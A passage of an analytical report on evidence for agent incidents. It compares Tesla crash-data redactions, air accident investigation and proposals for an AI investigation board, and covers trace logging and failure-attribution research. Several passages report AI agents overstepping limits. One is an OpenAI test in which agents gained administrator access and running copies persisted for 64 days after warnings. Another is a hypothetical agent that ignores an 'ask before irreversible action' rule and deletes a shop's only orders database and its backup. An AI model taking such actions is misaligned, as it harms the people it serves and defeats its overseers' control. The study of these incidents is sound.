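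Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, last updated in October 2026, found that in almost all of its driver-assistance reports, Tesla hides the crash description, the software version, and whether the car was on a road for which the system was approved. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the industry's reports, nearly 4,000 crashes. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota hide almost none of their descriptions. Electrek, a news site, campaigns against the redactions, but readers can check its counts against NHTSA's public data.

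Tesla argues that rivals would normally have to spend a great deal to learn what they could learn from its crash data, according to The Drive's account of a court filing. The argument has some merit. A rival could learn more from thousands of Tesla's crashes than Tesla could from the few its rivals report, so their openness does not prove that disclosure would be harmless for Tesla. A rival could also use software versions to track whether each update made the cars safer. But that information is just as clearly useful to buyers and regulators, and an investigator needs the version to find out whether an update caused a crash.

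The *Washington Post* sued NHTSA for the hidden entries. In 2026 the judge accepted that releasing the crash descriptions and the hardware and software versions would cause competitive harm, but found that NHTSA had not shown such harm for the entry about approved roads, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). Harm still matters after the *Argus Leader* ruling because a 2016 amendment to the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold records under most exemptions only if they reasonably foresee harm from release. Tesla can fairly cite the decision as support, but the decision rests on a forecast of harm and does not establish that any carmaker has lost business by publishing a crash report.

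Tesla soon provided some evidence against its own position. It had also been the only operator of driverless taxis to hide the descriptions of their crashes. In May 2026 it released all 17 descriptions, each a few sentences long, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reprinted them. In six of the crashes, another road user hit a stationary Tesla. In two, a remote operator took over from the software and then drove into a fence or a construction barricade. The taxis also hit a chain, a trailer hitch and an electrical pole.

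These descriptions make it much easier to judge fault. Without them, a reader would have blamed the driving software for hitting the fence and the barricade, when a person was steering. A rival could not reconstruct the software from them, and the most embarrassing detail, the remote operators' driving, is hardly a technical secret. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a description of a taxi crash in Dallas in September 2026, which suggests that Tesla has kept these reports public.

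It has not extended the practice to driver assistance. In March 2026, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) asked NHTSA to protect marked information about eight more incidents. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla had redacted the reasons. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on further cases that an investigation had identified despite redacted federal records.

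Electrek identifies such cases by matching the entries still visible, such as the city, time and speed, with local news. In Clute, Texas, police thought that a driver who died might have had a medical emergency. Tesla's report showed that driver assistance was on and that the car was travelling at 104 mph. Those two entries raise questions that the police account did not, though they do not establish who was at fault.

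Late reports are a separate problem from redactions, because a regulator can read redacted material but has to wait for a late report. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an audit because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened.

### The missing snapshot in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance on. He bent down to find his dropped phone, and the car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla.

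They wanted what Tesla calls a snapshot, a file that the car assembles after a crash and sends to the company. Tesla can turn it into an annotated video of what the car detected, how it interpreted what it detected, and what it decided to do. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a trace. Tesla said that it could not find the snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent it. It did not refuse to produce the file on grounds of secrecy.

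That was wrong, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) explains. The plaintiffs had asked for the crash data in May 2023. In August 2024 they obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, and that autumn their experts recovered the whole snapshot, along with proof that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then admitted it had held the data from the start, and called its failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence.

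Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker known as greentheonly found the file within minutes on a copy of the computer's memory. The car had marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did after an upload. A Tesla software engineer testified that somebody at the company had probably deleted the central copy too. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to repay the plaintiffs the cost of recovering it.

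The jury saw a video that the hacker had made from the snapshot. It showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a person at about 116 feet, while planning a path through where the couple stood. Tesla's lawyer said this proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. Both claims can be true. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in just under two seconds, so a warning at first detection would have left a distracted driver little time, but McGee could have seen the end of the road much sooner.

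In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that it awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. It is uncertain how much the missing data contributed to the verdict. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably affected the verdict significantly. Tesla called the dispute irrelevant and asked the court to throw out the verdict, partly because the jury had heard so much about it.

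Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, also filed a brief supporting Tesla, arguing that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt non-standard features. The Chamber listed the appeal as pending.

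Jurors in an open courtroom therefore watched, frame by frame, what Tesla's software had detected and planned. Tesla's lawyer called the data "amazingly helpful" and objected mainly to how the plaintiffs portrayed Tesla's search for the data. A rival who watched the video would have learned how the 2019 software behaved on one road, but not how Tesla had trained it.

The plaintiffs could prove Tesla wrong only because the car contained a second copy of the data. The hacker says that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the same data from a new crash. Customers of AI agents are usually worse off, because the model runs on the developer's servers and they have no hardware to examine. If the developer of the bookshop's agent searched its servers and reported that it had no chain of thought for the day of the deletion, the bookshop would have no chip that an expert could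 examine to check that claim.

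## How do air accident investigators handle makers' secrets?

US law requires airliners to carry recorders. After a crash, the airline must preserve them, and a government agency takes custody of them and decides what to publish. Unlike the plaintiffs in the Tesla case, who at first relied on the maker to find the file, investigators can therefore get the main record of what happened without the maker's help.

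### What the recorders store

Airliners carry two recorders. The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' speech, their radio calls and other cockpit sounds. The flight data recorder stores measurements, called parameters, from all over the aircraft. The US rule, eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, lists 91 parameters, the last three of which concern the Boeing 737's rudder system. Airliners built after 19 August 2002 must record the first 88, while some built before late 1991 need to record only 18.

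| Kind of parameter | Examples | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Altitude, airspeed, pitch, acceleration | What did the aircraft do? |
| Pilots' inputs | Control column, rudder pedals, throttle levers | What did the pilots try to do? |
| Response | Positions of the control surfaces, thrust of each engine | Did the response match the input? |
| Automation | Autopilot status, thrust command | Was a computer or a pilot in control? |
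| Sensors and warnings | Angle of attack, master warning, computer failure | What information did the pilots and computers have? |

The rule lists the pilots' inputs separately from the positions of the control surfaces. A flight data recorder can therefore show a mismatch between the two, which Toyota's crash recorders could not.

As with cars, the list leaves out the software and mostly covers what a rival could measure by buying the aircraft, so the maker loses little when regulators publish the list. For example, the entry for computer failure shows that a computer failed but not why. The software contains the maker's solutions to problems its rivals also face, and the maker can show regulators what they need for certification without publishing the software.

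The recorder runs from the start of the takeoff roll to the end of the landing roll, and the airline must keep at least the last 25 hours of data. The airline must also keep the documents needed to convert the stored values into ordinary units, which limits the maker's control over who can read the data. A new recorder can still be hard to read. When an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in 2019, German investigators said they lacked the software to read its recorder, and French investigators did it instead.

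Regulators have required flight recorders to store more parameters over time. In 1958 recorders stored only five, according to PlaneFYI's *Flight Data Recorder (FDR)*. In 1991 and 1994, two Boeing 737s suddenly rolled and dived into the ground, and neither recorder stored the rudder's position. The NTSB needed more than four years to conclude that the rudder had probably jammed in the second crash. During that investigation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, acted on NTSB recommendations and proposed recording more parameters, partly so that the industry could spot trends before an accident.

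Cockpit recordings have also become longer. The FAA's *Revisions to Cockpit Voice Recorder and Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations*, a 2008 rule, extended some of them, in practice from 30 minutes to two hours. That was still too short in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody switched off the voice recorder in time, and it overwrote the crew's conversation during the blowout. Later that year, Congress ordered a move to 25-hour recordings.

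### The maker inside the investigation

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the international rules for investigations. It makes preventing accidents their sole objective and excludes apportioning blame or liability. The country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, and the country that designed or built the aircraft may send a representative. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the NTSB represents the United States when the aircraft is American, and it can bring technical advisers under its supervision. Boeing's engineers usually take part in foreign investigations as advisers.

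For accidents in the United States, the NTSB uses what it calls the party system. Only the FAA has a right to join an investigation, but the investigator in charge can invite other organisations whose staff or products were involved, if they can supply qualified technical people. These often include the airline, the aircraft and engine makers, and the pilots' union.

The maker knows the aircraft better than the NTSB does, and the system gives the investigators access to that knowledge on several conditions:

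- The maker must promptly hand over whatever it learns during the investigation, including the findings of its own internal reviews.
- It may not release information about the investigation without the NTSB's approval.
- Its representatives may not be lawyers or represent claimants or insurers and, where practicable, should not have been directly involved in the accident.
- The NTSB may show one party's confidential information to the others, though it must protect confidentiality as far as possible.

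In return, the maker learns early what went wrong and can use that information internally to fix safety problems. It may propose findings and a probable cause, but only the NTSB determines the cause.

The NTSB has punished companies that broke the conditions. It removed Tesla from an investigation in 2018 for publishing information about a fatal crash in California. In 2024, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the Alaska Airlines investigation after the company gave reporters unreleased details about the accident.

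A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to steer investigators away from its mistakes. In *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a study of the NTSB, the RAND Corporation warned that this conflict of interest threatened the integrity of the party system. The NTSB's legal powers reduce the danger. It can issue subpoenas that a federal court will enforce, copy records regardless of their date, take possession of evidence, and decide how and when it is tested. After a reportable accident, the airline must keep all records related to it, including internal memos.

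Whatever their legal powers, investigators cannot recover a record that nobody made. The NTSB wanted the records of the factory work in which Boeing removed the panel from the Alaska Airlines aircraft and put it back without its bolts, but Boeing said it had found no such records.

### Who decides what becomes public

A maker cannot use trade-secret law to keep relevant records from the NTSB, but the U.S. Code limits what the NTSB may do with the secrets it receives. The NTSB may give a secret to another federal agency or a congressional committee that asks for it, or to a court under an order that keeps it confidential. It may also disclose a secret to the public to protect health and safety, normally after letting the company comment. In 2024 Congress extended these provisions to other confidential information, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Disclosure, availability, and use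 of information*.

The Code of Federal Regulations sets out the procedure. The company marks each page it considers secret. Before disclosing any of this material, the NTSB invites the company's comments and gives it at least 10 days' notice. The NTSB may publish the material when necessary to support a key finding, a safety recommendation or the probable cause. The company can object and has time to go to court, but it cannot veto disclosure.

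This test is more useful for incident evidence than asking only whether a passage is a trade secret. A passage can be valuable to competitors and still be necessary to explain an accident. The change-log sentence in the bookshop's case, about rewarding the agent for not asking questions, is an example. The NTSB can also withhold some of what it reads from the public, including trade secrets that companies submit during investigations, according to its *Exemptions & Filing a FOIA Appeal*.

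Cockpit recordings have stronger protection, mainly for the pilots' sake. The NTSB is not allowed to publish the audio, but it must publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when most of the other factual reports become public. Angle of Attack's *FAR DECODED* reprints a rule under which the FAA does not use the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences.

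Under the U.S. Code, someone who sues over a crash can get more of the recording only if a judge reviews it privately and finds that the published transcript does not give the claimant enough information for a fair trial. The judge must then limit the recording's use to that case and seal it if it becomes evidence.

A similar rule could work for an agent's chain of thought. An investigator would publish the passage in which the agent confused the two databases, and a court could unseal more of the reasoning for the parties if the bookshop showed a need for it. The secrecy would protect the developer's methods rather than pilots' right to privacy, but in both cases most of the record is irrelevant to the cause.

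In its regulations, the NTSB interprets the ban on using its reports in damages suits as covering only the report that contains the board's conclusions, not the investigators' factual reports. A claimant can therefore use the measurements but has to hire an expert to argue what they mean.

When another country leads an investigation, that country controls publication. The NTSB must keep its records of the investigation confidential until the final report is published or two years have passed since the accident, unless the other country agrees to an earlier release. The NTSB may refer to those records in a safety recommendation at any time, and it did so after the two 737 MAX crashes.

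### What the recorders showed about the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Divers found the flight data recorder within days. It had recorded nearly 1,800 parameters, far more than the US rule requires, over 19 flights.

The Indonesian investigators published a preliminary report a month after the crash. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the left one read about 20 degrees higher than the right. An automatic command moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The pilots countered it with switches on their control wheels, but the command returned a few seconds later. This happened more than 20 times. Data from the previous flight showed the same fault, which that crew survived by cutting power to the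 motor that moved the tail.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, and killed 157 people. According to the preliminary report, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 75 degrees while the right read about 15. The flight recorder showed four automatic nose-down commands. The third did not move the tail, which suggested that the crew had cut power to its motor. The power was evidently back on by the fourth, which pushed the nose down shortly before the crash. Investigators could work this out because the recorder stored the commands and the tail's position separately.

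The commands came from software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had added it to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s, and had not described it in the pilots' manual. The recorders showed what MCAS did and which sensor reading had set it off. They could not show why Boeing had let one sensor trigger it, why it kept repeating, or why the pilots had not heard of it. The answers came from other evidence:

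| Question | Main evidence | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Why could MCAS move the tail so far? | Boeing's design and certification records | Boeing had raised the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees per activation when it extended MCAS to low speeds |
| Why did one sensor seem safe enough? | Boeing's safety assessments | Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds |
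| Did Boeing have reason to doubt that? | An internal record of a 2012 simulator test | A Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds and called the result catastrophic |
| Why did pilots know so little about MCAS? | Internal notes, emails and messages | Staff had worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and training |

The Indonesian investigators used the design records and safety assessments in their final report of October 2019. The report listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the airline's maintenance, and a Florida repair shop's miscalibration of the left sensor. A US House committee obtained much of the rest, holding five hearings and collecting about 600,000 pages of documents before it reported in September 2020. In a settlement with federal prosecutors in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two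 of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

These reports explained the crashes without printing the MCAS code. They described what triggered MCAS, how far it moved the tail and how soon it acted again. A rival would mainly have learned from them not to rely on one sensor. The documents most damaging to Boeing concerned cost, training and what the company had told the regulator, and had little technical value to a competitor.

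The bookshop's case would probably follow the same pattern if the fault lay in the agent's design. The log of tool calls would show the delete command and the database name the agent had read. The developer's test results and emails would show whether the developer knew that its agent confused similar names. Reading these records would not require access to the weights.

The 737 MAX also shows the danger of slow disclosure. Within a month of the first crash, the flight recorder data had shown how the aircraft behaved. The FAA warned airlines about the fault, but the fleet kept flying. In December 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The public learned of the analysis at a House hearing a year later, after Flight 302 had crashed.

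Good recorder data did not settle every dispute. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributed the false sensor reading to an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's production. The NTSB thought that an object, probably a bird, had hit the sensor, and that the report included too little about the crew's actions. It also complained that Ethiopia had left out the NTSB's latest comments, which the NTSB then published itself. Under Annex 13, the other countries involved can comment on the draft, but the country in charge of the investigation writes the conclusions.

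### NASA's confidential reports

Accident investigators start work only after a crash or a serious incident. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can also voluntarily report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to a public database.

People report their own mistakes partly because the FAA generally imposes no penalty if they broke a rule unintentionally and report it to NASA within 10 days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA has no power to punish anyone, so people have less to fear from telling it the truth.

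The scheme's reports are good evidence that a hazard exists but much weaker evidence of how common it is, because nobody knows how many people don't report what they see. They are nearly useless for establishing fault in a particular case, since NASA doesn't verify most of them and deliberately removes identifying details. A similar database for agents could still help the bookshop indirectly. If it contained 40 earlier reports of agents deleting the wrong database, the developer could hardly claim the mistake was unforeseeable.

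Nvidia executive Justin Boitano told Axios (*Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*) that SAFE, an industry proposal for sharing reports of agent incidents, is modelled on NASA's scheme. He also compared an agent's harness, or scaffold, to a flight recorder. This combines the work of two institutions that aviation keeps separate, since NASA collects people's accounts and the NTSB reads the recorders. Axios reports that SAFE has no formal protection for companies that disclose damaging details. Without such protection, SAFE would lack the main incentive that makes NASA's scheme work.

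### Proposals for an AI investigation board

OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 prompted calls for an AI equivalent of the NTSB. In September, *'Urgency Is Real'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that experts wanted a new federal investigative agency, and quoted the argument that luck had limited the harm so far but was no substitute for law. In November, members of both parties proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

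Other proposals in Congress focus on reporting. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) is meant to improve how the government tracks and processes AI security and safety incidents. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a planned law with mandatory incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but mentions no independent investigation board. Officials who learn of an incident through a required report may still need a separate power to obtain the trace.

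The United States has tried a weaker kind of board for cyberattacks. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022, was made up of officials and industry experts. It had no subpoena power, so it relied on companies to cooperate. In 2024 it reported that a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft had let hackers use a stolen signing key to read US officials' email. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key. The department dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were examining another major intrusion. An AI board would need the legal powers and independence that this one lacked.

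It would also need a standard record to examine. All large airliners record the same core parameters, in memory built to survive impact, fire and seawater. Agents have no comparable standard. Routine deletion, or an agent with administrator access, might destroy their traces. The equivalent of a crash-proof recorder would be a copy that neither the agent nor the company could alter. It would have to cover much more than a flight recorder's 25 hours. In the July incident, 64 days passed between the first warning sign inside OpenAI and the shutdown of the last running copy of the model, according to dates in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026).

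Nguyen and colleagues make a criticism that would apply to an investigation board, though they do not discuss one. They argue that investigators who start from a model's behaviour risk making the company's defence for it, because the incident then looks like the unforeseeable act of a rogue machine. They would start with managers' decisions and the environment in which the model ran. OpenAI's staff, for example, let the test run continue after a monitoring alert in June, and resumed it in July after discovering that agents had gained administrator access to an internal system.

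The 737 MAX case supports much of their argument, since the flight recorders showed what MCAS did, but investigators needed Boeing's documents to learn why. Still, they knew which documents to look for because the recorder data had already pointed to the automatic commands. A board that could subpoena both an agent's traces and the developer's internal correspondence would not have to choose between them. Independent researchers who review an incident on terms agreed with the developer, as METR did in August, can't compel it to supply either.

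A practical objection is that a national board could investigate only a tiny fraction of agent incidents. Airliners seldom crash, but agents may delete the wrong files every day. The board would almost certainly not investigate the bookshop's loss. It could still help small claimants by setting the standard for what every agent must record, much as the NTSB's recommendations lengthened the list of what aircraft must record.

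The bookshop also wants a finding of fault that leads to compensation, which air accident investigators deliberately avoid making. If a board's conclusions could be used against a developer in court, the developer's engineers would have a reason to say less. If the board kept everything confidential to encourage them to talk, the bookshop would be no better off. US aviation law keeps the board's conclusions out of damages suits but lets claimants use the underlying facts. For agents, that would mean giving the bookshop the verified trace and leaving a court to decide who should pay.

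## What does an agent's trace record, and can it locate a fault?

A court that obtained the bookshop's trace would still have to find the mistake in it and decide who was responsible. Regulators have defined what each reading from a car or an airliner means, but an agent's trace is mostly text, and each company chooses what it logs.

### The deletion, line by line

Suppose the bookshop keeps its old test data in a database named bookshop-test and its customer orders in one named bookshop-latest. The table shows an invented trace of the deletion and which parties would normally have each entry.

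| Line | Time | Entry | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10 | Run starts with model version 4.2 and scaffold version 7.0 | Deployer; developer (model version) |
| 2 | 14:02:10 | System prompt, including the rule "Ask before any action that cannot be undone" | Deployer, developer |
| 3 | 14:02:10 | Credentials: administrator of the bookshop's whole database account | Deployer, database host, bookshop |
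| 4 | 14:02:11 | Employee's request to remove the old test data | Bookshop, deployer, developer |
| 5 | 14:02:19 | Tool call: list databases with "test" in the name | Deployer, developer, database host |
| 6 | 14:02:20 | Result: bookshop-test, last changed 14 months ago; bookshop-latest, last changed today | Deployer, developer, database host |
| 7 | 14:02:41 | Reasoning: bookshop-latest must be the latest copy of the test data | Developer |
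| 8 | 14:02:43 | Approval check: passed, under a manager's standing permission to change databases | Deployer; bookshop (the permission) |
| 9 | 14:02:44 | Tool call: delete bookshop-latest and its backup | Deployer, developer, database host |
| 10 | 14:02:47 | Result: both deleted | Deployer, developer, database host |
| 11 | 14:02:52 | Message to the employee that the test data is gone | Bookshop, deployer, developer |

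The developer has most of these entries because the model runs on its servers, and at each step the scaffold sends the model the conversation so far, including the system prompt and tool results. The developer doesn't have lines 3 and 8, because the scaffold handles credentials and approvals itself. Line 7 is the only entry that the developer alone has. The database host keeps its own log, which may show where the command came from and whether anyone can still restore the data.

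The trace shows at least four possible faults, but it doesn't settle which of them should count as the cause. The bookshop let the agent administer everything, including the only backup. The employee did not name a database. The model disregarded the rule in line 2 and the date in line 6. The scaffold treated a general permission to change databases as permission to delete one.

### Logging formats and duties

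Many companies log their agents in a format from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops common standards for monitoring software. The format's basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out how to record a call to a model, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* does the same for agents. The format is still changing. In April 2026 OpenTelemetry marked the conventions for model calls as in development, and Greptime's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions* (2026) lists additions in every recent release, such as details of tool calls in version 1.38.

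A shared format would let an outside expert read the bookshop's trace without the deployer's own software. However, the conventions make recording the text of prompts, replies and tool calls optional, because it may be sensitive. A default log could therefore show that the agent called a deletion tool at 14:02:44 but not which database it deleted.

TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* points out that the standard fields identify the agent's name and version, which a programmer needs to fix a bug, but not who authorised the agent, under what limits, or whether those limits held. An auditor also wants that information, which is in lines 3 and 8 of the bookshop's trace. A deployer can add fields for it, but other companies may define theirs differently.

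The EU's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. It lists required entries only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. The Act uses "provider" and "deployer" differently from AI researchers. The software firm that sells the agent under its own name would usually be the provider, and the bookshop, which uses the agent, would be the deployer.

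The EU has postponed these duties, as the Commission proposed in 2025. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains that stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027, and systems that serve as safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2028. Neither date would help the bookshop, because an agent that tidies up databases is unlikely to count as high-risk.

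### Which records point to which causes

The framework of Ezell and colleagues is more specific than the AI Act about what to keep. Its three kinds of cause form a chain in which system factors make a failure more likely, contextual factors trigger it, and a cognitive error is the last step before the harm. In the bookshop's case, the loose approval check is a system factor, while the similar names and the vague request are contextual factors. Line 7 records a cognitive error, specifically one of understanding, because the agent had the date but did not recognise what it meant.

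Ezell and colleagues sort the evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. For each category, they recommend including some of the evidence in the incident report and keeping the rest for investigators who ask.

| Evidence | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and identifiers |
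| System documentation and access | Links to published documents, the exact model and system version, settings such as random seeds | Training and evaluation records, change logs and, if the incident is severe enough, scaffold code and secure access to the model |
| Tool information | Which tool and version the agent used, what it allows and what access it requires | What the agent tried to do with the tool, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

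Disclosing the middle column would reveal very little that a developer keeps secret. The bookshop could learn from it which model version had run and that the agent had a tool that could delete whole databases. The bookshop would probably need the last column to read lines 7 and 8.

Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. They also suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent makes financial decisions or uses people's accounts. An agent with administrator access to a shop's only copy of its orders would be a good candidate for longer retention.

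Their framework sets out which explanations investigators should consider and what they should look at. Other researchers have measured how often someone who reads the records chooses the right explanation, which the framework does not cover.

### How often can a reader find the faulty step?

In these experiments, researchers give a language model the record of a failed run and ask it which component and step caused the failure. They then compare its answer with a label, usually written by human experts. A component is part of an agent system, such as a planner or a web browser, so identifying the right one doesn't by itself show which company is at fault.

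Who&When, a dataset from 2025, contains 184 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that diagnosis using one underlying model identified the faulty component in 51 to 54% of these runs and the faulty step in about 13%. Chen, Wang and colleagues think accuracy was low partly because Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. They judged that developers could not reliably find the fault from such a record in at least 21% of the cases.

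Chen and colleagues therefore built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures from three agent systems. It includes complete inputs, outputs, tool logs and configurations, along with software to rerun each system. They could then remove parts of the record and measure the effect.

| What the reading model received | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Everything except the inputs | 56% | 19% |
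| Everything except the configuration and system design | 57% | 23% |
| The full trace | 66% | 30% |
| The full trace and the ability to run the system again | 67% | 33% |

Fuller traces improved accuracy much more than replay did, although replay in this experiment covered only simple checks of single steps. Inputs helped most in finding the faulty step. They come mainly from the user, the deployer and the tools, which weakens the claim that fault-finding depends on model internals. The configuration and system design also helped, but they are more likely to contain the deployer's secrets.

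The best method from late 2026 does better on short runs. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works backwards, selecting steps in which one agent handed work to another or a distinctive number or name reappeared. A language model then reads the selected steps in detail, with a brief outline of the rest. On Who&When, given the correct answer to each task, the model found the right step in 46.7% of cases. On LongRCA, a collection of 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps, it found the right step in 23.6% of cases without being given the answer, and came within five steps in 36.2%.

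When Luo and colleagues gave the same model the complete text of every step instead, accuracy fell to 39.1% on Who&When and 19.3% on LongRCA. An investigator may do better with a well-chosen extract than with the complete trace, which suggests that a developer could disclose less without weakening the investigation. But the selection program needed the complete trace to choose the extract, so someone independent would have to run it or check its choices.

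A court could not base a finding on a method that is wrong more often than right. Human readers have trouble too. When Chen and colleagues' experts first labelled the failures independently, their agreement on the step was 0.64, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They then discussed the uncertain cases to settle on a label.

Locating a fault is hard partly because researchers define the faulty step differently. Who&When looks for the earliest error that was decisive for the failure, which in the bookshop's trace is line 7, where the model misunderstood the name. Chen and colleagues blame a later step if a component there was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it, which puts the fault in line 8, the approval check. The choice of definition could decide who pays, since a fault in line 7 suggests the developer is responsible, while one in line 8 suggests the deployer is.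 Choosing between the definitions is a legal question that a more detailed trace would not answer.

The scores may also be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step, without reading anything, was right 67 to 96% of the time in their tests. They also used replay to search 596 failures by agents serving simulated airline and shop customers for the first database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of the failures (11%) had such a step. In most of the others the agent had given up, and labelling one step as decisive was a convention. On the failures where replay could confirm the decisive step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

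The bookshop's case is one of the easier ones, since deleting the only backup plainly made the task impossible to put right. That test would pick line 9, where the harm became irreversible, but an investigator would still need the earlier lines to find out why the backup was deleted.

Another problem is that artificial errors can be recognizable from their wording alone. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each produced by replaying a successful run up to some point and then injecting one error. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that looked at each step in isolation. In the 311 runs of one agent system, it found the faulty step every time, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found it in 58.8%. Because the classifier could not compare a step with the rest of the run, it must have relied on wording differences left by the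 injection.

On another dataset, a similar classifier scored 66% on injected errors, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1. On errors that agents had made on their own, the classifier scored only 20%, compared with 55% for GPT-4.1. Real incidents involve agents' own errors, so investigators should give little weight to a method that has been shown to work only on injected ones.

Investigators may not always need to find the exact step where an agent failed. For example, it might be enough for an expert to show that the bookshop's loss came from a missing confirmation. *VERSE* (2026) reports that reading a trace identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step where it happened.

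### Testing a cause by running the agent again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished transcript can't distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. They would restore the agent to the moment before the suspected mistake, change only the suspected cause, and let the agent continue.

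In the bookshop case, an expert could rebuild the two databases with invented data and run the same model version a hundred times from line 6. Suppose the agent deletes the wrong database in 30 of those runs, but in none of another hundred in which the orders database is named customer-orders. The misleading name was then a cause of the deletion. Restoring the misleading name but having the scaffold require the employee's confirmation before each deletion might also prevent the loss. Replay can show that either change would have prevented the loss, but not which party had a duty to make it.

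*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used replay to score diagnoses in a setting much like the bookshop's, a simulated back office where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. The researchers collected 62 failures that recurred when the same agent tried again. Each of 13 models read a failed run, chose a step and proposed one replacement action. The researchers restored the simulation to that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue five times. As a control, they also ran five continuations with the agent's original action.

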